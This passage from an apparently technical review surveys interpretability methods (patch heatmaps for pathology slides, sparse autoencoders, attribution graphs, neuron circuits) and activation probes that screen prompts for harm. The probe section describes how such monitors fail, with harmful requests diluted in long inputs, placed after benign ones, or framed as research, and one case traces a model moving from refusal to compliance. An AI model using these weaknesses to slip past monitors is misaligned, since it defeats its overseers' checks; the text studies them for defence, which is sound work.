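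For the gene *FASN*, the scores from Single, LRP and integrated gradients correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. For *ERBB2*, the correlations ranged from about 0.15 on one slide to 0.64 on another. Attention did worse for both genes. This is good evidence that patch scores can recover local biology from a slide-level label, but the task suits them unusually well because the label was constructed as a sum over patches, so the true rule had no interactions. A mutation or a survival time may not break down into patches this way.

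Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide and counted the types of cell in them. In one group of slides, immune cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the cells, which fits a known sign of the virus. In another, tumour cells made up 74%, and a pathologist found no typical sign of HPV anywhere on five of those slides. A third group stood out for immune cells outside the tumour. All its slides came from the tonsil, where HPV-related tumours are common, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the tonsil. The highest-scoring patches can thus differ considerably between slides with the same label, which a single heatmap would not show.

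### Where removal tests mislead

When part of an image is deleted, most image classifiers need something in its place, and the replacement may distort the prediction. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that MIL avoids this problem because the model accepts bags of any size. But it may still classify small bags poorly. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on bags of exactly 30 digit images and then gave it smaller ones. Its accuracy fell to as little as 15%. Training on bags of 1 to 30 images kept accuracy above 92% at every size.

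The problem may be milder on real slides. Luo and colleagues trained one model on samples of 2,048 patches and another on samples of 500 to 5,000, and the two had similar accuracy and explanations. But a removal test goes far below those sizes. For a slide with 10,000 patches and a model trained on samples of 2,048, the last fifth of each curve comes from bags smaller than the model saw in training. Lowest-first removal may also leave only tumour, with none of the surrounding tissue that a real sample includes.

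Single runs the model on each patch alone, the smallest possible bag. Hense and colleagues describe a slide from an HPV-positive tumour that the model wrongly classified as negative, with an output close to 0. Its patches all scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when run separately, so a reader could not have predicted the slide's output from those scores. LRP showed evidence for HPV at the edge of the tumour, where a pathologist found many immune cells, and stronger evidence against it inside.

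Single may also have an advantage in the removal test. Near the end of lowest-first removal, only the highest-scoring patches remain. Those patches scored highest under Single because each produces a high output on its own, so the output will tend to stay high. Single's average rank of 1.8 partly reflects this similarity between the method and the test.

Redundancy also means that one misranked patch can reduce a heatmap's score to zero. In the example with 1,000 tumour patches, suppose the heatmap ranks 999 of them at the top and the last one at the very bottom. Highest-first removal then leaves that patch until the end, so the output stays at 1, the area rises from 0.10 to 1.00, and the heatmap's score drops from 0.90 to zero, the same as for random scores. If the model responded to the average amount of tumour instead, the mistake would barely change the score. The score thus depends on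 the model's aggregation rule as well as on the heatmap, so comparing methods on one model is safer than comparing scores between models.

A good result shows that the model's output depends more on the highlighted patches than on the others, at least when patches are removed in this way. The test is an intervention, and attention weights often fail it. But it uses only the order of the scores, so two heatmaps that rank the patches identically get the same result even if one gives a patch ten times as much credit. It also doesn't show whether two kinds of tissue had to occur together for the model to produce its output.

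### Rules over tissue types

Symb-xMIL addresses that last question. It is impossible to run a model on every subset of 10,000 patches, so Luo and colleagues first sort the patches into a few tissue types. With three types, they only need to run the model on eight combinations.

They then write down candidate rules, such as "mixed OR tumour", and check which rule the outputs follow most closely. Let $\lambda_q(S)$ be 1 if the set of tissue types $S$ satisfies rule $q$ and 0 otherwise, and let $X_S$ be the slide with only those types left in. The *alignment score* is the correlation between the rule and the model over all the sets:

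$$r(q, f) = \operatorname{corr}_S\bigl(\lambda_q(S),\, f(X_S)\bigr).$$

The table gives a worked example of this for an invented slide. "Tumour" patches lie entirely inside the tumour, "mixed" patches partly inside it, and "normal" patches outside it.

| Tissue left in | Model output | Mixed OR tumour | Tumour | Mixed AND tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
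| Mixed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tumour | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal, mixed | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, tumour | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed, tumour | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Alignment score** | | **0.98** | **0.61** | **0.43** |

The best of the three rules is "mixed OR tumour", meaning that either kind of tissue is enough. A heatmap would colour both red whether the model needed one or both. The rule also passes the brevity test, unlike a list of 10,000 patch scores. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) similarly argues that additive MIL's heatmaps of important regions give users limited insight.

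Luo and colleagues tested the method on bags of digits with three known rules: 4 AND 7, 4 OR 7, and "if there is a 4, there must be a 7". The true rule ranked first among 39 candidates each time, with average scores of 0.95 to 0.99, while the runners-up scored 0.68 to 0.78. An earlier method, which compares rules with the interactions between groups instead of with the outputs, found only one of the three rules.

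They then examined 160 slides with metastases. The model was almost perfect on this task, with a score of 0.995, yet its behaviour fell into four clusters:

- In 68 slides the usual rule was "mixed OR tumour", as one would hope.
- In 41 slides, mostly with very small metastases, the model relied on mixed patches. The most common rule was "if there is normal tissue, there must be mixed tissue".
- In 26 slides, nearly all with large metastases, normal tissue tended to count against a positive verdict.
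- In 25 slides the usual rule was "normal OR mixed", so tissue without any marked tumour supported a verdict of cancer.

In the last cluster, the model seems to have reached the right answer for the wrong reason. To test this, Luo and colleagues copied normal patches from these 25 slides into matched healthy slides, and the model's prediction changed to cancer in 21 of 25 cases. They suspect that the patches carry some misleading signal, but the patches may instead contain tumour that the annotators missed. Luo and colleagues found a slide where LRP highlighted two similar-looking pieces of tissue, only one of which had tumour annotations. The copying test shows that the patches influence the model, but a pathologist would have to re-examine them to say why.

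Without the candidates that contain NOT, the slides fell into almost the same clusters, but different rules described some of them. "Not normal", for instance, became "mixed OR tumour". The best rule is therefore only one of several possible descriptions of the behaviour. Correlation also ignores the size of an effect. If the outputs in the table were rescaled linearly to run from 0.90 to 1.00, every alignment score would stay the same, even though no removal would change the verdict. The doubts about unusual inputs also apply to this method, because it removes whole tissue types.

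Its use for finding new patient groups is less convincing so far. Luo and colleagues grouped head and neck cancers by the rules of a model that predicts HPV. Survival differed slightly more between these groups than between patients with and without the virus (p = 0.04 versus p = 0.06). But about 9% of random groupings with the same mix of HPV-positive and HPV-negative patients separated survival as well as the rules did, and Luo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

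### Arrangement, stability and chance

Neither a heatmap nor a rule over tissue types shows whether the model uses the position of the patches. Position matters to pathologists, who grade prostate cancer largely by how well the cells form glands. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) shuffled the patches' coordinates without changing their vectors. The transformer's score fell from 0.929 to 0.927 for ranking slides by prostate-cancer grade, and from 0.845 to 0.843 for subtypes of breast lesion.

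They suggest that this happens because the mix of tissue is easier to learn than its arrangement. Every patch carries some information about the mix, so the model soon predicts most labels correctly, and the small remaining error does little to train it on arrangement. Their alternative, ResTopoMIL, learns the mix first and freezes that part. It then trains a second part on the remaining errors, with a penalty if that part fails to distinguish a real slide from a shuffled one. Shuffling lowered ResTopoMIL's score from 0.943 to 0.905 for prostate cancer and from 0.901 to 0.835 for breast lesions. Some of that drop may come from the penalty, which trains the model to treat shuffled slides differently.

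In a cleaner test on digits, all bags had the same mix of odd and even digits, and a bag was positive if five particular digits lay close together. Attention pooling scored 0.505 and a transformer 0.532, both close to guessing, while ResTopoMIL scored 0.987. The contrast is less stark on real slides because a single patch is about an eighth of a millimetre wide and can show part of a gland by itself.

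This makes heatmaps easy to misread. The software displays each patch's score at its position on the slide, so a pathologist may see a red ring around a gland or a red line along the edge of a tumour and conclude that the model responds to that shape. A model that ignores the position of patches would give the same output if those patches were scattered across the slide. Removal tests can't show whether a model ignores position, because they take patches away but never move them.

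Stability is another concern, and it predates the current methods. In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2015), Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues pointed out that a slight change in the training data can make a classifier find the abnormality in a different part of the image. They compared several classifiers on five datasets, including breast tissue, retinas and lung scans, and found that choosing between them could involve a trade-off between accurate labels for bags and stable labels for instances. Stability needs some care to measure, because two versions of a model that each flag 10 of 1,000 patches, with none in common, still agree on 98% of the patches. Heatmaps can be faithful to each version and still be a poor guide to the disease, because they highlight different patches.

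Changing how a classifier is trained can improve its attention heatmaps, but the new maps describe only the retrained model, not the one already in use. Chraki and colleagues used a second set of attention weights to find contrary evidence in bags of digits, and the same approach might separate tumour from healthy tissue that resembles it.

Highlighted patches may also stand out by chance. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches whose scores are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. About half of such slides will have at least one patch above 3.2. A researcher who picks that patch and tests it as if it were the only one gets a p-value of about 0.0007. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) applies selective inference, a family of methods designed for this situation, to MIL. Selective inference computes the p-value by comparing the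 patch only with cases in which the same procedure would have picked it. This guards against mistaking noise for a pattern, but a patch can differ from its surroundings for a real reason and still have no effect on the classifier's prediction.

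## Features of single tokens and the links between them in language models

The encoder in a slide classifier processes each patch separately. A language model mixes its pieces much earlier, because attention adds information from previous tokens to each token's activation. But the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual tool for interpreting those activations, processes them one at a time. Its training loss is a sum over tokens, and the features it assigns to a token depend only on that token's activation, so shuffling the activations changes neither the loss nor any token's features. Training programs often do shuffle them. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), for example, collected activations in a buffer of 128,000 and drew random batches from it.

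In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that using this loss means assuming that features at different positions in a text are statistically independent and that the number of features needed doesn't depend on the position. Neither assumption fitted the two language models they examined. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, and activations varied along more dimensions late in a text than early.

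An SAE can still find a feature that describes a whole passage, since one activation can summarise many tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites evidence that the activation at a full stop encodes a summary of the sentence before it. But the loss favours features for common words. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that some short word sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others in the training text, so reconstructing the common ones well lowers the average error most. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a popular SAE for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, reconstruct common single tokens.

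Adding a lookup table that supplies a default activation for each token leaves the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to account only for the rest of the activation. In SAEs trained this way, fewer than 5% of features responded to any token on its own. This result comes from GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, and may not hold for newer models.

### Testing features of reasoning

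To find features of reasoning, researchers usually pick the features that are more active in texts that reason step by step than in ordinary texts. But reasoning texts also contain more of certain words, such as "wait" and "let", so this method would also pick a feature for one of those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens.

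They begin with a simplified argument for why SAEs might favour such words. Suppose an activation has a part of size 1 along a single direction that marks the word "wait". Another part, also of about size 1, encodes the reasoning and is spread over 100 directions in a different mix each time, so its entry along each direction is typically about 0.1. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, all at right angles, minimising the loss shrinks every entry by $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, and sets entries smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the entry for "wait" falls from 1 to 0.8, while only about 5% of the reasoning entries survive, retaining about 1% of that part's squared length. Real SAEs learn their own directions, so the argument shows only that SAEs could favour such words.

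Ma and colleagues used six open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and two collections of reasoning texts, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and collection, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. The insertion methods included putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and adding short phrases.

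Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features in each combination responded to the inserted tokens. This count is generous because it includes any feature whose average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective method. The main results cover 1,400 candidates from three of the models, of which 44% showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations), 30% showed a smaller one, and 26% showed no effect large enough to count.

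Ma and colleagues gave a harder test to 248 of the candidates that hadn't responded. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detects and then search for two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning texts that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that didn't activate it. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with a target of three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

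This is strong evidence against calling a feature a "reasoning feature" just because it is more active in reasoning texts. It is weaker evidence that the models have no internal representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues cut all texts into pieces of 64 tokens, which are too short to hold much of a long argument, and they note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. A capable model with ten attempts might also find counterexamples for most features, including those for concrete topics.

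They also amplified three of the features in one model, and accuracy never improved. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to as little as 13.6%. The amplification was twice each feature's highest normal activation, so the drop may reflect general damage to the model.

### Features of turns and chunks

One response to these problems is to train the SAE on units larger than a token. Der and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each turn in a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. Averaging largely cancels details that vary from token to token but preserves a topic or tone that persists through the turn. Each turn then has 128 active features, whereas a standard SAE with the same setting has 128 for every token.

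In one example, the model answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. Two of the turn's features described incorrect answers to such puzzles and numerical errors stated with confidence. The token features described digits and arithmetic but not the mistake.

Der and colleagues chose that example by hand, but a larger comparison on 2,000 turns showed a similar pattern. They gave a language model judge a summary of a turn and two lists of features, and asked which list described the turn more completely. The turn-level list won 88% of its comparisons. The result depends somewhat on the judge, which chose almost at random when Der and colleagues supplied the start of its answer.

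Token features did better than turn features when the judge had to use a list of features to pick the right text out of ten. Accuracy was 95% using the token features with the highest activation at any one token, compared with 74% using turn features. Rare words identify a text well, and averaging mostly removes their traces. In document A from the earlier example, ten hostile tokens among 1,000 would contribute only 1% of the average, so a turn-level SAE might miss the threat a moderator is looking for.

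Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from ordinary text. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the chunk's average activation. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk that the model processed separately. Neighbouring chunks usually share a subject but not exact wording, so features for the subject help prediction more than features for particular words.

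The token-level baselines were a standard SAE and a *temporal SAE*, which trains part of its dictionary to respond similarly to adjacent tokens. All the SAEs used the same model, training text and dictionary size. Among 1,000 random features from each, a judge found a stable high-level concept in 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's and 17.2% of the standard SAE's. Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage in the top five of 749 in 77% of cases, compared with 64% for the temporal SAE.

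Wang and colleagues also tested reasoning features on texts rewritten to remove cue words such as "wait". A rewritten sentence might convey backtracking by describing a blocked route and a decision to try another. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original texts, the temporal SAE detected the most reasoning.

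Backtracking is one of five kinds of reasoning in the study, and the overall gain looks smaller. The overall score averages how often a feature detects reasoning without cue words and how often it ignores cue words without reasoning, so a feature that never responded to anything would score 50%. The standard SAE scored 46.6%, the temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions that combine the two chunk-level objectives between 59% and 64%. The chunk features also haven't passed the test that the token features failed, because the rewritten texts were fixed in advance, whereas Gemini kept searching until it found failures.

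Features of larger pieces are also harder to connect to the model's computation. The model computes an activation at each token and uses it in the next layer, but no layer computes the average over a chunk. A chunk feature may therefore describe the text well without corresponding to anything the model uses. Mean-Chunk's features steered generated text towards their concepts better than the others did, which suggests that many of them have some influence, but a chunk feature can't show which token introduced a concept, or when.

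### Features of reasoning steps

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each step of written reasoning as one piece, splitting the text at punctuation or line breaks. The encoder, a small language model, reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses them into a sparse vector. A decoder must then regenerate the current step from that vector and the earlier text, so the vector needs to hold only what the current step adds.

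Yang and colleagues trained probes on the vectors to see what information they contain. The table compares one version of their method with token features combined over the step. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

| What the probe predicts | Simple baseline | Token features | Step features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the step is correct, GSM8K (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
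| Whether the step is correct, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Whether the step is logical, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| Length of the step, GSM8K (error, lower is better) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.0 |
| First token of the step, GSM8K (perplexity, lower is better) | 61.0 | 61.6 | 2.7 |

The largest gains are for length and first token. The decoder needs both to reproduce the step, so training practically forces the vector to contain them. For correctness, step features gained six percentage points on the easier problems and nothing on the harder ones.

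Yang and colleagues suggest that language models partly represent whether a step is correct before they generate it, but the experiment can't show this because the encoder is given the finished step as input. The encoder also starts as a copy of an existing model and is trained on a new task, so its features may differ from anything that was active in the model that generated the reasoning. The encoder's features describe the text of a step, which is useful for checking reasoning but doesn't explain what produced it.

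### Separating context from new information

Lubana and colleagues keep the token as the piece but drop the assumption that tokens are independent. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation $h_t$ of token $t$ into two parts that share one dictionary $D$:

$$h_t = D z^{\text{pred}}_t + D z^{\text{new}}_t + \text{error}.$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part $z^{\text{pred}}_t$ of the current activation from the preceding activations, using the current one to weight them. A standard SAE then encodes the remainder as a sparse code $z^{\text{new}}_t$. On web text, the reconstruction error matched that of the best standard SAE in the comparison.

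In stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event, while the codes of ordinary SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. In conversations, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable codes linked the words according to the correct reading, while the codes of a standard SAE followed the misleading one.

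Lubana and colleagues also ran a small intervention test. The model read a long random walk on a network of nine words and learned from it which words were neighbours. The team then replaced the code for the current word with the code for another. With the predictable code, the model's next-word predictions changed in the way the network implied for four of the nine words, compared with none for the other codes.

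The method gives up some readability because the predictable part, which makes up around 80% of the reconstructed activation by size, isn't sparse and so can't be reduced to a short list of named features. People can read the sparse remainder much like ordinary SAE features. Training was also unstable in some cases, and in a deep layer of a Llama model the sparse part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may work better there, because late layers discard context that the next token doesn't need.

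### How attribution graphs connect features

A list of features, whatever the size of the piece, doesn't show how one feature leads to another or to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced *attribution graphs* for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the active features at each token and layer. Each becomes a node. Other nodes stand for the input tokens, the likely next tokens, and the parts of the activations that the features fail to reconstruct.
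2. Hold certain quantities fixed at the values they had on this prompt, including the attention weights and the scaling factors in each layer. Only linear operations then remain between one feature and the next.
3. Compute a weight for each link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ in a later layer, possibly at a later token.
4. Remove the nodes and links that contribute little to the output.
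5. Group nodes with similar meanings, read off the main paths, and test them by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

The weight in step 3 is

$$w_{s \to t} = z_s \, \mathbf{e}_t^\top \mathbf{J} \, \mathbf{d}_s,$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the direction it adds to the model's activations, $\mathbf{J}$ is the linear map that carries this to the target's location, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction the target responds to. If the source has activation 2 and each unit of it raises the target's input by 0.3, the link has weight 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues took their features from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of the model's MLPs.

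Fixing the attention weights makes the calculation possible but leaves part of the decision unexplained. Suppose a model is answering a question about the state that contains Dallas. At the last token, one attention head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.9 and passes 0.9 units to a "Texas" feature, so the graph shows a link of 0.9 from "Dallas" to "Texas". But the word "state" may have made the head attend to "Dallas". Suppose that without it, the weight would have been 0.2 and the "Texas" feature would have received only 0.2 units. The graph doesn't show this effect of "state" because it treats the 0.9 as a constant. Layer-wise relevance propagation makes the same simplification for tissue slides.

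To explain the weight, one would have to look at pairs of features. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from an earlier one. If each is a sum of contributions from features, the score becomes

$$\Bigl(\sum_i a_i \mathbf{q}_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} \Bigl(\sum_j b_j \mathbf{k}_j\Bigr) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, \mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}_j,$$

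where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' activations. With 32 active features at each token, that is 1,024 terms for one attention head and one pair of tokens. Each term is an interaction, since it disappears if either feature is inactive.

One graph explains only one prompt because its links are calculated with some quantities, such as attention weights, fixed at their values for that prompt. A different prompt activates different features and produces different attention weights, so the links change. To support a general claim about the model, a researcher has to build graphs for many prompts and check which paths recur.

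### Graphs of longer conversations

Graphs over tokens quickly become too large to read. Der and colleagues estimate that a conversation of 250 tokens has about 128,000 candidate nodes across four layers. If the conversation has ten turns, a graph with one set of features per turn has about 5,000 candidate nodes.

One such graph covered a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links, and automatic pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links. A small graph assembled by hand from these traced the repetition back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The path is plausible, but it is a single case, and someone else might have chosen a different path from the same 110,000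 links.

Der and colleagues tested the strongest links in 300 other conversations by adding a small amount of the source feature and measuring the effect on the target. The target nearly always moved in the direction predicted by the link's sign. The predicted and measured sizes of the effect agreed less well, especially in longer conversations and for turn-level features. A linear approximation works best for small changes, so these tests provide little evidence of what would happen if someone removed a feature completely.

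Another of their experiments shows how easy it is to misread such a graph. They wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions, one of which asks the model to show its working in mathematics problems. When the user asked for 347 times 28, that paragraph received 7.0% of the attribution from the system prompt, compared with 6.2% for a neutral question. The change was in the expected direction for all eight questions they tried. But an even split among the 12 paragraphs would give each one 8.3%, so nobody would have picked out the relevant paragraph without that comparison.

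### Behaviours that need few neurons

Some decisions depend on surprisingly few parts of a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced such decisions through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This avoids reconstruction errors because the neurons are part of the model. Their method also holds attention weights fixed when it ranks the neurons, but they then test the selected neurons in the unmodified model.

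One task was subject-verb agreement, as in choosing "are" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues kept the highest-ranked neurons and set all others to their average activations. The model has about 459,000 such neurons at every token, but keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of its preference for the right verb, so they were nearly sufficient. They were also necessary as a group, because replacing only those 200 almost eliminated the preference.

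A list of 200 neurons may pass the brevity test, but describing how the neurons work together takes far more detail. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to preserve just over 80% of the preference, which is certainly too many to pass the test.

They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activation of five of the groups altered the model's answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

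This is good evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step, and it passes the intervention test. But the tasks favour short explanations, because the sentences follow fixed templates, each answer is a single word, and the researchers knew in advance which intermediate steps to look for. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

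### Searching long inputs for interactions

Another approach looks for groups of input pieces that jointly affect the model's output, without examining the model's internals. Long inputs have too many groups to test individually, so Kang and colleagues' algorithm, *SPEX* (2025), assumes that only a few matter and that most of those are small.

SPEX describes the model's output with a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. Let $f(S)$ be the output when only the words in $S$ are visible. Any such function has the form

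$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

with one coefficient $F(T)$ for each group $T$. Take a sentiment score for the words "not" and "good", which is 0 when both are hidden or only "not" is visible, 1 for "good" alone, and −1 for "not good". The coefficients are 0.5 for "not", 0 for "good" and −0.5 for the pair. The exclusive-or rule, which gave both pieces a Shapley value of zero, has one nonzero coefficient apart from the constant, and it belongs to the pair.

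If few coefficients are large, an algorithm can find them from a limited number of well-chosen inputs. SPEX does this with a method adapted from signal processing, and it handles about 1,000 pieces. For 100 pieces and groups of up to five, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model, which is a tiny fraction of the about 79 million possible groups but still takes a lot of compute for a large model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by using a further regularity. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. The paper checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. When one member was removed from one of the strongest groups, the remaining group was also among the strongest in more than 80% of cases.

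ProxySPEX hides random sets of words and records the model's output for each. It then fits *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, to predict the output from the visible words. The trees approximate the model with less compute, and the algorithm can calculate their coefficients exactly. In the review and caption tasks, the largest 200 or so coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

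Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a method that gives each piece one additive score. The inputs were film reviews and question-answering passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 pieces. ProxySPEX predicted the output on new sets of visible pieces about 15% to 25% more accurately. It kept improving with more runs after the additive method had stopped, which suggests that the additive method's remaining error came from interactions between pieces. ProxySPEX also found words whose removal changed the output by over 20% more than removing the words the additive method found.

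Explaining one decision on a 512-word text still takes about 37,000 runs at the largest setting tested. The accuracy figures also come from unusual inputs, because each random set hides about half the words. A model may rely on different combinations of words when it reads the complete text, just as a slide classifier may behave differently on a small bag of patches.

ProxySPEX could also miss an interaction that has no smaller ones inside it, such as an exclusive-or. Gradient-boosted trees choose one word at a time, and in an exclusive-or neither word improves the prediction until the other is in the tree. Butler and colleagues' evidence suggests that such cases are rare in film reviews and image captions, but they may be more common in code or legal text, where one clause can reverse another.

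### Where features and links run out

Single features are enough to explain an output when a concept appears at identifiable tokens and its presence largely determines the output. The neuron for naming a capital is an example, although researchers had to intervene on it to show that the model uses it. An explanation also needs the links between features when the same features could lead to different answers. Features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" might all be active whether the correct answer is the state or its capital, and "good" supports opposite verdicts depending on whether "not" applies to it.

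Both kinds of explanation become impractical when hundreds of small influences add up, as in the mildly hostile document B. Decisions that depend on where the model attends are also hard to explain with graphs that take the attention weights as given.

A standard attribution graph explains the choice of one next token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, each with the answer so far as part of its input. A turn-level graph combines them into one, but it averages over the turn and so loses the order in which the model wrote its steps.

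## Detectors that combine token scores over very long inputs

A probe provides much less detail than an attribution graph. It gives each token one number, which measures how strongly that token's activation points to a chosen concept, such as harmful intent. A rule then combines these numbers into one judgment about the whole prompt. AI companies use probes to screen live traffic because the model has already computed the activations, so scoring them takes very little extra computation. Researchers can also use probes to test local-to-global transfer directly, by changing the rule or the length of the prompt and counting the errors.

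In multiple-instance learning terms, the prompt is a labelled bag and its tokens are unlabelled instances. Training adjusts the token scores until the combined results fit the prompt labels, so the scores depend partly on the rule that combines them.

### Common rules

Let $\mathbf{a}_j$ be the activation of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, and let $s_j = \theta^\top \mathbf{a}_j$ be its score, where $\theta$ is the direction the probe has learned. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compare six rules:

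| Rule | Score for the prompt | Where it assumes the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | Throughout the prompt |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | In any single token |
| Last token | $s_n$ | At the end, where the model has gathered it |
| Softmax | $\sum_j e^{s_j/\phi} s_j \,/ \sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ | Mostly in the highest-scoring tokens |
| Attention | $\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{a}_j} s_j \,/ \sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{a}_j}$ | In tokens that a second learned direction, $\mathbf{q}$, can pick out |
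| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | In one run of about $T$ tokens |

The softmax rule weights tokens as in the two-document example, with $1/\phi$ in place of $\beta$, so it can behave like a mean or a maximum. The attention rule computes each token's weight separately from its score. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" scores high for the concept, but "research" and "purposes" get most of the weight, so the probe classifies the text as harmless. Someone looking only at the token scores would probably have guessed the opposite.

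Some probes combine the tokens' activations first and then score the result. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) does this for the mean, maximum, last-token and softmax rules. The order of these two steps doesn't matter for the mean, but it does for the maximum, because taking the largest value of each entry separately can produce a vector that matches no single token's activations.

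### Conversations of ordinary length

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to detect *high-stakes* conversations, in which the text indicates that the outcome could cause significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic texts of about 20 to 200 words and tested them on conversations from six other collections, including medical dialogues and exchanges about mental health.

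The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, with only small differences between them, and the last-token rule did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and these three rules use every token. The two maximum rules did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words there are enough to determine the stakes.

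The probes scored above 0.91 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But at a threshold where the best probe flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model given the same task. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, so the probes may also have learned GPT-4o's way of labelling high stakes.

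The attention probe scored some hand-written examples too high and others too low. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Placing a harmful request after a request for a travel itinerary could lower the probe's score. This second error is a mild case of dilution, because no test conversation exceeded 4,000 tokens.

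### From short prompts to 900,000 tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested much longer inputs. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using about 3,000 mostly short prompts. To make long test prompts, they combined a short request with the contents of several code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

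Most of their probes pass each activation through a small network before scoring it. Their *MultiMax* probe has several heads, each with its own scoring direction, and adds up the highest token score from each head. The probe they selected for further work takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Another rule computes a moving average of the scores from a probe trained with the mean, giving each new token a weight of one half, and uses the highest value.

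The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each detector missed and the percentage of harmless ones it flagged.

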